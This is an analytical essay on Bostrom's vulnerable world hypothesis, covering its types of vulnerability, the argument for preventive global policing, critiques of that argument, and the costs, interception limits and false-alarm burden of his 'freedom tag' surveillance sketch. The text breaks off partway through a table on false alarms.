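# Preventive global policing for a vulnerable world, and whether it could be run in secret

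## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it polices individuals and governs states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its usual formulation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in the journal *Global Policy*. Most of the attention has gone to what the hypothesis implies if a discovery ever puts mass destruction within almost anyone's reach. The only general protection Bostrom can find in that case is to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack before it happens.

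Surveillance here means systematically recording what people do and say, and searching the records for particular signs. Preventive policing uses surveillance to stop forbidden acts before they happen, whereas ordinary policing mostly investigates afterwards.

### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technique. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People can't put balls back, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, someone will eventually draw it.

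Bostrom acknowledges that the urn metaphor is crude. Inventors often have some idea of what they are about to find, so the balls should have textures that hint at their colour. Some balls also pull others out with them, and many competing inventors are reaching into the urn at once. The scientist Michael Nielsen adds in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that a technology's danger depends on what else exists. Fire is much less of a threat where people have fire-retardant materials, firefighters and safety laws. A ball's colour can therefore change after it is drawn, and Bostrom accordingly describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing.

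### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact about nuclear physics. In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report in which Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

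In this invented history, Szilard realizes that he must keep his discovery secret, but that other physicists are bound to make it too. He could ask those most likely to make it to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret further. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

The real Szilard met a milder version of the same dilemma. Spencer Weart reconstructed the episode in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) from the physicists' papers and from interviews. Szilard patented his ideas on the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, but his British colleagues suspected that he was after money. In early 1939, once news of uranium fission had reached New York, he proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February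 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. To explain why silence might become necessary, he had to spell out that fission might release neutrons, that these might cause a chain reaction, and that this might lead to very dangerous bombs. The French did not reply, and in March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

Szilard's circle then won promises of cooperation from prominent physicists in Britain and the United States. But according to the Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard*, the effort at self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused to join. Weart lists several motives for the refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed the credit of publishing first to raise money. They also doubted that manuscripts passing privately around four countries would stay out of German hands.

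The episode only partly supports the thought experiment. Weart also found that a little over a year later the physicists' self-censorship had become fairly complete. By then they were withholding several results important for a bomb from the journals, including that a reactor could make plutonium and that enough uranium-235 could be isolated for an explosive mass. Secrecy could help in 1940 because a bomb still required a series of separate discoveries and then an enormous industrial effort, whereas in the world of easy nukes a single sentence would reveal how to make one.

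Bostrom continues the story with Szilard confiding in Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The government tries to ban nuclear physics outside high-security laboratories, but it can't explain the ban in detail without creating the hazard it fears. Universities shut their physics departments, and the students and professors who have lost their field speculate about the reason. Some guess right, and a few of those can't resist showing colleagues that they know. Careless employees reveal details, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists work it out independently.

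When many people know a secret, it can be likely to leak even if each person is unlikely to publish it. If each of *n* people who know the secret has an independent chance *p* of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, that chance is about 95 per cent.

Someone might also publish on principle. Bostrom imagines opponents of the ban arguing that a government is dangerously unaccountable if it justifies draconian measures with secret information. To be accountable, those in power must answer to people who can examine their actions and correct, punish or stop them. Citizens can hardly do this if they aren't allowed to know what the measures are for. The American magazine *The Progressive* acted on a similar belief in the late 1970s, when it published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department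 of Energy.

Once the secret is out, the authorities can only try to control the ingredients. They could ban glass production and seize batteries, but shards would remain in the landscape for a long time and some people would have hidden supplies. In the optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities, and the state responds with informant networks, police raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb from the ruins.

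### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...". This condition is his name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features.

The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group on their territory to carry out illegal acts, in particular acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves or protect global commons, especially where vital security interests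 are at stake. The third is diverse motivations. The world's many actors have a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many are driven to a substantial degree by money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it.

"Semi-anarchic" thus covers individuals as well as states. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders. They survive because a murderer can ordinarily kill only a few people. Bostrom worries about how much harm the same failure would do if individuals had far more destructive means.

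Bostrom also sets a threshold for devastation. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. By comparison, the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. The threshold is deliberately far short of extinction, because Bostrom wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thinks that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

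Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and says only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson grants that Bostrom makes no claim about our world, but objects to the impression among technologists that small groups are steadily becoming more dangerous. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, that lethality per dollar was about the same for nuclear weapons as for the AK-47 rifle, and that there was no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

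This is a good reason to doubt that the world is already moving towards easy nukes. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which covers every technology that anyone might ever develop. A single abrupt exception could break a flat trend. Nielsen points out that nobody can test such a claim in the usual way, because there are far too many possible technologies to explore. Past surprises can still make it more or less plausible. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

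The probability that the hypothesis is true therefore remains a matter of judgment. Bostrom takes the strength of the case for comprehensive surveillance and global governance to be roughly proportional to that probability, so the case for the policy is uncertain too. This proportionality overstates the case for surveillance alone, because the hypothesis could be true in ways that watching individuals would do little about.

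### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. A pathogen that could kill billions after a single release would qualify even if it took the same team a year to make.

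In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, which removed much of the reason to attack first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, and each would have had to fear that the other was considering a first strike.

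In Type-2b, many small actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that ordinary driving and heating warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people devastate civilization by accident when they first use it. Bostrom imagines a high-energy physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed the possibility consider the chance negligible, but analyses can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope.

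Only Type-1 centres on watching individuals. The danger there comes from a few people, hidden among billions, whom punishment doesn't deter, so the authorities must stop them before they act. In the worse-warming case, emissions take time to build up, the state can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does no great harm if some of them get away with it. Better risk assessment in a physics laboratory wouldn't require cameras in people's homes either. Bostrom does allow exceptions within Type-2b, such as an invention that lets criminal organizations grow out of control.

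With a safe first strike, the dangerous actors are states, and a government that perfectly controls its own citizens can still launch the missiles. Domestic surveillance might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their populations. The remedy for Type-2a is effective governance between states. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe define this as a world order with one decision-making entity. They take no stand on whether that entity should be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation.

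A severe Type-1 vulnerability could require both remedies: preventive policing within every state and some means of compelling reluctant states to adopt it. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, for example, one country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed.

### Four ways to stabilize the world

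Nothing in the hypothesis implies that civilization is doomed. To stabilize the world against a vulnerability, in Bostrom's usage, is to change the conditions that would turn it into a catastrophe, and he considers four ways of doing so:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that the world no longer contains a large population with a wide, recognizably human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
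4. Establish effective global governance.

He expects only limited help from the first two, since halting invention everywhere would be unrealistic and ruinous, and a change of motives would have to reach almost every dangerous person on earth. The other two are preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates preventive policing with the "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck that would let computers and officers monitor the wearer. He stops short of recommending it, but concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for building up such powers, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other considerations may outweigh.

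## The argument from easy mass destruction to preventive policing

Bostrom doesn't set out his case for preventive policing as a numbered argument, but the steps are easy to recover:

1. A Type-1 technology, one that puts mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups, may arrive.
2. If it does, some of the people able to use it will belong to the apocalyptic residual.
3. Giving up dangerous research, changing people's motives, censoring information, restricting materials and deterring attackers would each fail against some technologies of this kind, so none of them offers general protection.
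4. States that watched everyone closely enough could intercept attacks before they happened.
5. There is therefore a reason to build that capacity, though other considerations may outweigh it.

### Whether such a technology is coming

Nobody has a defensible probability for the first step, but the history of weapons is fairly reassuring. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago could. If that is even roughly right, explosives, automatic weapons and aircraft have barely raised the number of people one person can kill, and an invention that raised it greatly would be unusual.

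Biology may be the exception, because a pathogen spreads by itself and the attacker's effort doesn't limit the number of deaths, as it does with a gun. Bostrom worries about DNA synthesis machines and about steadily improving techniques that let amateurs do what only well-funded professional laboratories could do before. He doubts that the benefits of do-it-yourself "biohacking", such as glow-in-the-dark house plants, justify spreading those abilities.

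This makes a biological Type-1 technology conceivable but doesn't show how likely one is. Bostrom doesn't estimate how hard it would be for a novice to make a pandemic pathogen, or how fast the difficulty is falling. The argument doesn't need these estimates, because its first premise is qualified by "may", but its conclusion is therefore uncertain too.

### How many people would use it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. He bases this on the variety of human character and circumstances rather than on surveys or crime statistics. He argues that this variety is so great that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people will take it. Some would act from ideological hatred, for revenge or under a delusion. He also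 expects imitators, since after one attack everybody would know that a person can destroy a city.

These people wouldn't have to cooperate or even know of one another. But they would have to be able to use the technology. If only one in a hundred of them could follow the recipe, the relevant number would be 80.

One objection is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction. People can already do terrible things with fire, vehicles and poisons, and very few try. Most violent groups want things like territory or money, which they couldn't get if civilization collapsed, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are presumably fewer, and probably less well connected and less competent.

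Bostrom concedes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than are willing to engage in malicious hacking. But he notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. These two organizations show that the residual isn't empty, though they hardly show that it has 8,000 members. The point about competence is weaker than it looks, because a Type-1 technology by definition requires little competence.

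How much the exact number matters depends on how destructive the technology is. Bostrom suggests that if an invention let an average person kill at least a million people, it might be roughly as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the world's population, is now about 1.2 billion deaths. Simple division gives the number of successful attackers needed to reach it, if no two of them kill the same people:

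| Deaths each attacker can cause | Attackers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

A residual of 8,000 or even 4,000 capable people is more than enough in every row, which is why Bostrom expects so little from shrinking it. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

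Bostrom doesn't print a calculation, but a short one fits his assumptions. Cutting the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 saves civilization only if the number of attackers needed lies between those two figures. He treats that number as very uncertain and spreads the probability about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of between 4,000 and 8,000 people is no more likely than one of between 1 and 2. There are about 13 doublings between 1 and 8,000. Halving the residual removes one doubling, and so about a thirteenth of the risk, or 7.7 per cent. For a residual of *R* people, the proportional reduction is log 2 / log *R*. That is 10 per cent if *R* is about a thousand and 5 per cent if it is about a million, which matches his range.

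By the same arithmetic, the objection about rarity would hold for some technologies if the true proportion were low enough. Suppose it is one person in a billion, or eight people in the world. Civilization would then survive any technology that let each of them kill fewer than 150 million people, which covers the first three rows of the table but not the last two. The second premise is therefore quite secure for the most extreme technologies, but for less destructive ones it depends on the true proportion, which nobody has measured.

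In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes measuring the residual. He warns against treating it as a fixed group of people and wants to know which experiences lead someone to join it. He suggests that living under totalitarianism does. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance could increase the danger. More intrusive policing would bring a creeping totalitarianism and radicalize more people, which would then seem to call for more policing.

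Ćirković therefore recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged. The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. He relies on a novel and on general literature about life under totalitarian regimes, and doesn't estimate how much of the residual such regimes produce. A programme would also have to remove 85 per cent of a residual of 8,000 just to reach the 1,200 in the table's first row. By the same reasoning, surveillance that doubled the residual would add only about 8 per cent to the risk, so the vicious circle would have to repeat several times before it became a strong objection on these grounds alone.

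He briefly mentions a better reply, which is that even a Type-1 technology probably requires some minimum number of people working together. If an attack takes a team of five, halving the number of willing people divides the number of possible teams by about 32. Shrinking the residual might then do much more good than Bostrom estimates, because potential attackers would struggle to find one another.

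### Whether anything else would work

The argument depends most on its third premise. Bostrom claims that each alternative to policing would fail to protect against some black balls, which is easy to misread as a claim that the alternatives are useless.

**Steering research.** Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention but favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy wouldn't make up for easier bomb-making. Slowing a dangerous technology can be worthwhile even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because a month's delay matters if each month without a defence carries a serious risk. However, this approach only works for dangers that people foresee.

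Ćirković thinks people could foresee much more of how technology will develop. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, showing which inventions depend on which others and which are black balls. Engineers develop technologies through many explicit steps, each building on established ones, so he thinks such a map must be possible in principle. He answers the objection that the task is hopelessly complex with a list of confident predictions that failed, including Orville Wright's that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. He concludes that the burden of proof is on the sceptics.

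Those failures show that experts can be too pessimistic, but they are not evidence that this particular project would succeed. Ćirković also doesn't address the severe information hazard that a good map of black balls would create. Its makers would face Szilard's problem whenever they tried to warn researchers away from an area, and somebody would still have to stop the researchers who ignored the warnings.

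**Changing people's motives** is unlikely to be a lasting solution, because even a large reduction in the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would leave some who do. Bostrom sees a use for it early on, when a new technology still requires special equipment and only a small group can operate it. If that group consists of specialists in one type of laboratory, screening applicants could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years. The United States already requires institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess the employees who have access to them. But bad actors can look for a country with laxer rules, and the checks focus on biological samples, while knowledge and techniques are increasingly the greater concern.

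He also allows that making many people slightly more benevolent could help indirectly, because society might become cooperative enough to support stronger institutions even if the worst people didn't change. He refers to work by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu on "moral enhancement".

Governments have legal tools for suppressing dangerous science, but Bostrom finds that these tools mostly protect military and intelligence secrets. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but it doesn't cover inventors who never apply for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further and classifies information about nuclear weapon design as soon as anyone produces it. Several American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists' debate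 over whether to withhold research on avian flu may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

Bostrom notes that this record probably makes censorship look less effective than it is, since a successful suppression might never become public. His more basic objection, that other people will make the same discovery independently, doesn't depend on the record.

**Restricting materials and deterring attackers.** Controls on ingredients work well when the ingredients are rare, which is the main reason nuclear weapons have stayed out of private hands. They fail when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries needed for "easy nukes". Deterrence would stop many ordinary criminals, but not the residual, who would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

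Adequate, affordable defences remove a vulnerability, and Bostrom wants funders to favour protective work such as monitoring disease outbreaks, building up public health services and improving air filters. Cheap vaccines and good protective equipment could make a civilization-ending pathogen manageable without surveillance of people.

He answers that defence may be much harder than attack, perhaps permanently. He doubts, for instance, that any technology could protect cities from nuclear explosions. A pathogen that masks and vaccines could contain wouldn't be a black ball by his definition, so the disagreement moves back to the first premise. The better the defences people build, the fewer future inventions will qualify as Type-1, and the weaker the case for policing becomes.

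Some optimists would go further and speed up invention in general, because they think every dangerous technology has an antidote somewhere in the urn. If people draw balls one at a time at random, a given black ball comes out before its antidote half the time. Drawing several at once helps a little, because the two may come out together. With 100 balls in the urn, drawing ten at a time lowers the chance that the black ball comes first from 50 per cent to about 45. Faster drawing would also shorten the wait for an antidote that comes second.

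The calculation is far too optimistic in assuming that people are safe as soon as they have invented the antidote. An attacker may have to release a pathogen only once, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and accepted almost everywhere. The optimists' warning about clumsy regulation is more convincing. Rules against dangerous biology can easily hold back vaccine research too, and people who would misuse the results are less likely to obey the rules.

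Rapid progress may be dangerous even if no single technology is a black ball. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that useful technologies can accumulate until civilization depends on so many connected systems that one shock brings it down. In his simplest model, a system needs all its parts and each can fail independently, so the risk grows with the number of parts, just as the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who share a secret. If a system has 100 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, it has about a 63 per cent chance of failing.

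Real systems have backups, but the backups can share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers found that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory. Manheim expects companies to invest too little in preventing such failures, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, however much its collapse harms everyone else.

Manheim presents inevitable collapse as a hypothesis, and it rests on several assumptions that could turn out false. For example, the trend would reverse if future technologies favoured robustness over efficiency. No amount of preventive policing reduces this risk, because nobody has to intend any harm. Manheim's remedy is to invest in resilience. The alternatives would still fail against easy nukes, but resilience is a serious competing use for the money and political effort spent on watching people.

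### Whether interception could work

A state can stop an attack only if it notices the preparations in time. Bostrom says its chances of doing so depend on how long the technology takes to use, how visible the necessary actions are, and whether they look different from things people have good reason to do. A state would detect someone assembling a bomb from unusual parts over a month much more easily than someone making a weapon from kitchen equipment in ten minutes, with movements that resemble cooking.

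He nevertheless thinks it plausible that a state using existing technology to the fullest could deal with "a considerable chunk" of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities, and that better surveillance will extend the range it can handle. The detection rates this would require are a separate problem. But even on his own account, surveillance is a partial remedy. Under the third premise, the alternatives are inadequate because each leaves gaps, so it would be inconsistent to excuse surveillance for the same fault.

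The best reply is that preventive policing probably has smaller gaps than other protections. Material controls work only for technologies that need rare ingredients, and a vaccine works only against particular diseases, while a system that can watch anybody do anything could be used against a threat that nobody had foreseen. This advantage lasts only as long as the people running the system know what to look for, which they may not in the first hours after a discovery.

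Hanson raises a different worry in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that existing forms of governance do especially badly with extreme scenarios. He suggests studying the policy world's poor response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. An institution with all the surveillance it needed might still ban the wrong research or ignore a valid warning. Bostrom's argument is about capacity, so it doesn't show that officials would use that capacity well.

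Bostrom's reason for preparing for interception before a black ball appears is that there may be no time afterwards. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. States might then have only days or even hours to respond, but a reliable system of universal surveillance would take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support.

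The case for building preventive policing early is persuasive for a sudden discovery. It is much less persuasive for a technology that becomes easier over a decade, with failed attacks and near misses along the way, because governments could build their defences as the danger grew. The case for building early therefore applies to fewer scenarios than the case for policing in general. Bostrom would add that warnings don't guarantee action. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

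### How strong the conclusion is

Each premise reduces the expected benefit of the final system. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a Type-1 technology arriving this century, that targeted measures and better defences would deal with half of the cases, and that interception would succeed in 60 per cent of the rest. Universal surveillance would then reduce the chance of devastation by 3 percentage points. With at least 1.2 billion lives at stake, the expected benefit is at least 36 million lives, but a rise of about 3 percentage points in the risk of lasting tyranny could cancel it.

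Reasonable people would choose very different numbers, but the exercise shows that surveillance should get credit only for reducing the danger that remains after cheaper measures have taken effect. Comparing a world under surveillance with a world that does nothing makes surveillance look much better than it should.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends such a system. Ćirković thinks some critics have misunderstood Bostrom, citing an article by Hobson and Corry as an example. As he reads it, the paper proposes measures that increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This defence is slightly overstated, because although a less likely threat weakens the reason for surveillance, a finished system would be just as powerful if the threat turned out to be small.

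Bostrom fairly clearly doesn't advocate building the High-tech Panopticon, and critics who say that he does are wrong. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against. He lists several costs, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people guarded and conventional. He warns readers not to take his brief treatment of the downsides as a sign that he finds them weak.

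The article appeared in a policy journal, and its opening list of policy implications states that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the dangerous invention exists. The closing paragraph asks readers with influence over such matters to consider that fundamental change may be the only general solution. These claims are conditional, but a hurried official could miss the conditions and read the paper as a recommendation. More importantly, the paper develops the case for such measures in detail and leaves the case against them mostly to others, so it can't justify a decision to build a surveillance system on its own.

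Bostrom's suggested first steps are much more modest. He says it might be prudent to begin with the fields where black balls seem most likely, and his examples come mainly from biotechnology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine. Suppliers could check their customers more carefully, and laboratories could track key materials and equipment, run background checks on some staff and make it easier to report wrongdoing. Funding bodies could ask whether a project's results would help a future bioterrorist.

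These measures would inconvenience a few thousand laboratories and companies, while the freedom tag would change the life of everyone on earth. They would do nothing against a black ball from an unexpected field, and Bostrom warns that even within biology their protection might be temporary. But unlike universal surveillance, they are worth having almost regardless of how likely the hypothesis is.

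## How the freedom tag system would work and what it would have to achieve

Bostrom uses the freedom tag to illustrate what it might take to stop the attacks that laboratory checks would miss. He describes it in a one-paragraph sketch titled "High-tech Panopticon". The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, in which a guard in a central tower could look into any cell without the inmates knowing when he was looking.

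Most of the parts already exist. Several countries use ankle tags as an alternative to prison, many police officers wear body cameras, and almost everybody carries a phone that can track them. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

### From sensor to arrest

Everyone would wear a neck tag fitted with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag would continuously upload encrypted video and audio to the cloud, where AI software would interpret them in real time. The software would classify the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

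If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches the video on several screens, listens through headphones and decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. The authorities may arrest or otherwise penalise the few wearers who refuse to stop after repeated warnings.

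People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them adequately, which in the sketch includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. To prevent abuse, software and human supervisors watch everything the officers do. Encryption would give people little protection from the authorities, because the cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

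Talking to the wearer first makes sense when the alarm is false, since most people could clear up a misunderstanding in a minute. But if the alarm is real and the weapon is nearly ready, the call gives the attacker a reason to hurry. An officer would sometimes have to send the drone before talking to the wearer, which would make false alarms much more frightening.

What the software looks for also matters. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a student newspaper's report on a 2019 talk by Bostrom, describes the AI as alerting officers to signs of a possible black-ball "idea", whereas the sketch in Bostrom's article is about activities. A system that searched for dangerous ideas would have to flag conversations and private notes, including those of scientists and novelists, and would raise far more alarms.

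Bostrom presents these details as illustrations and suggests some variants. Smart glasses could replace the necklace, and either device could have features its wearer would want anyway. Ordinary citizens could also do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 people chosen at random, who would have a duty to watch it and vote. If at least 10 per cent thought it deserved investigation, the authorities would receive the version that identified the wearer.

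The vote would filter out many false alarms, but it could also miss real attacks. Suppose that 5 per cent of citizens would find a typical innocent clip suspicious, and that 20 per cent would recognize a real attack. If they judge independently, about 3 per cent of innocent clips would get the ten votes needed to go further, and about 0.2 per cent of real attacks would get too few. The vote would also create an information hazard, because viewers might learn how to build a weapon from a clip of somebody building one.

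In another variant, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Bostrom offers this as a milder alternative to locking such people up after a series of attacks. It would be much cheaper and would leave most people untagged, but it would miss any attacker who wasn't on the list. Even a list that included 99 per cent of future attackers, which would require extremely accurate prediction, would leave the other 1 per cent unobserved.

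### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around US$140 a person a year, the world could monitor everyone continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP, but he doesn't estimate the price of a tag. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, so the system would cost about US$1.16 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects this year's world output at US$126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, or US$222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which allows for differences in prices between countries. The cost would be 0.92 per cent of world GDP at market rates and 0.52 per cent at purchasing power parity. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population at 8.2 billion, which gives almost the same results.

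When the article appeared in 2019, the claim was true on only one measure of world output. The world then had about 7.7 billion people, and on the IMF's figures the system would have cost about 0.8 per cent of output at purchasing power parity but 1.2 per cent at market rates. Economic growth has since made the claim true on both measures.

The world average obscures how much heavier the cost would be for poor countries. In a country that produces US$1,000 a person each year, spending US$140 a person on tags would take 14 per cent of national output. Richer countries would have to pay for most of the tags in such places, and they would have a strong reason to do so if one unwatched attacker could kill people everywhere.

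Whether US$140 is realistic depends heavily on the cost of analysing the video with software. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated that it would cost about US$30 billion a year to have AI examine footage from all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units of data that a model processes) per frame, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. That is roughly US$315 a camera each year, more than twice the whole budget for a tag, and it excludes hardware, data transmission, storage and staff.

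A person can do a great deal in ten seconds. Examining one frame a second from a single camera would cost about US$3,150 a year at the same price. But Patel also claims that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year. If that continued, the US$3,150 would fall to about US$32 in two years. Some level of analysis therefore looks possible within the budget fairly soon. It may not be accurate enough, because the estimate assumes a cheap model and the task may need an expensive one.

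Bostrom thinks that at US$140 a person the system would plausibly save money, even without counting the catastrophes it might prevent, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This saving depends on using the tags much more widely than his main argument justifies. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. A system also used to detect shoplifting and drug use would raise many more alarms and give many more people reason to fear it.

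### What makes preparations observable

The freedom tag system could stop an attack only if the attacker did something recognizable early enough for the software to raise an alarm, an officer to review the feed, and a drone or police unit to reach the attacker. If the review took ten minutes, a weapon that takes ten minutes to make would be ready before anyone was sent. The system would then have to act on earlier signs, such as gathering ingredients or reading instructions, which are much weaker evidence of intent.

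A patrol might reach someone in central London within minutes, but many people live hours from the nearest police station. To stop fast attacks everywhere, the system would need armed drones or officers close to every inhabited place, and US$140 a person probably wouldn't cover them.

Biological weapons would be hard to recognize by sight. Someone making a pathogen might use the same pipettes, incubators and gestures as someone making a vaccine, and the difference might lie only in a genetic sequence. If the sequence appeared on a screen, the tag could record it, and the software might detect a threat that an observer in the room would miss, but only if it could identify the sequence as dangerous. In a laboratory that legitimately studies dangerous pathogens, an attacker might do nothing unusual until releasing one.

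Attackers would also know about the tag and adapt. They could work under a cloth or in the dark, or set up equipment to run in an empty room. The authorities could treat a covered camera as suspicious, but people routinely cover their chests with coats, blankets and sleeping children.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are so rare. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 8 billion people and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them each day. The average person would have a false alarm only about once every 27 years, but the stations would have to review 800,000 innocent feeds a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 16,700 eight-hour shifts a day.

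The workload depends directly on the false-alarm rate:

| False alarms per person | Feeds to review each day | Eight-hour shifts each day |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 8 billion | 167 million |
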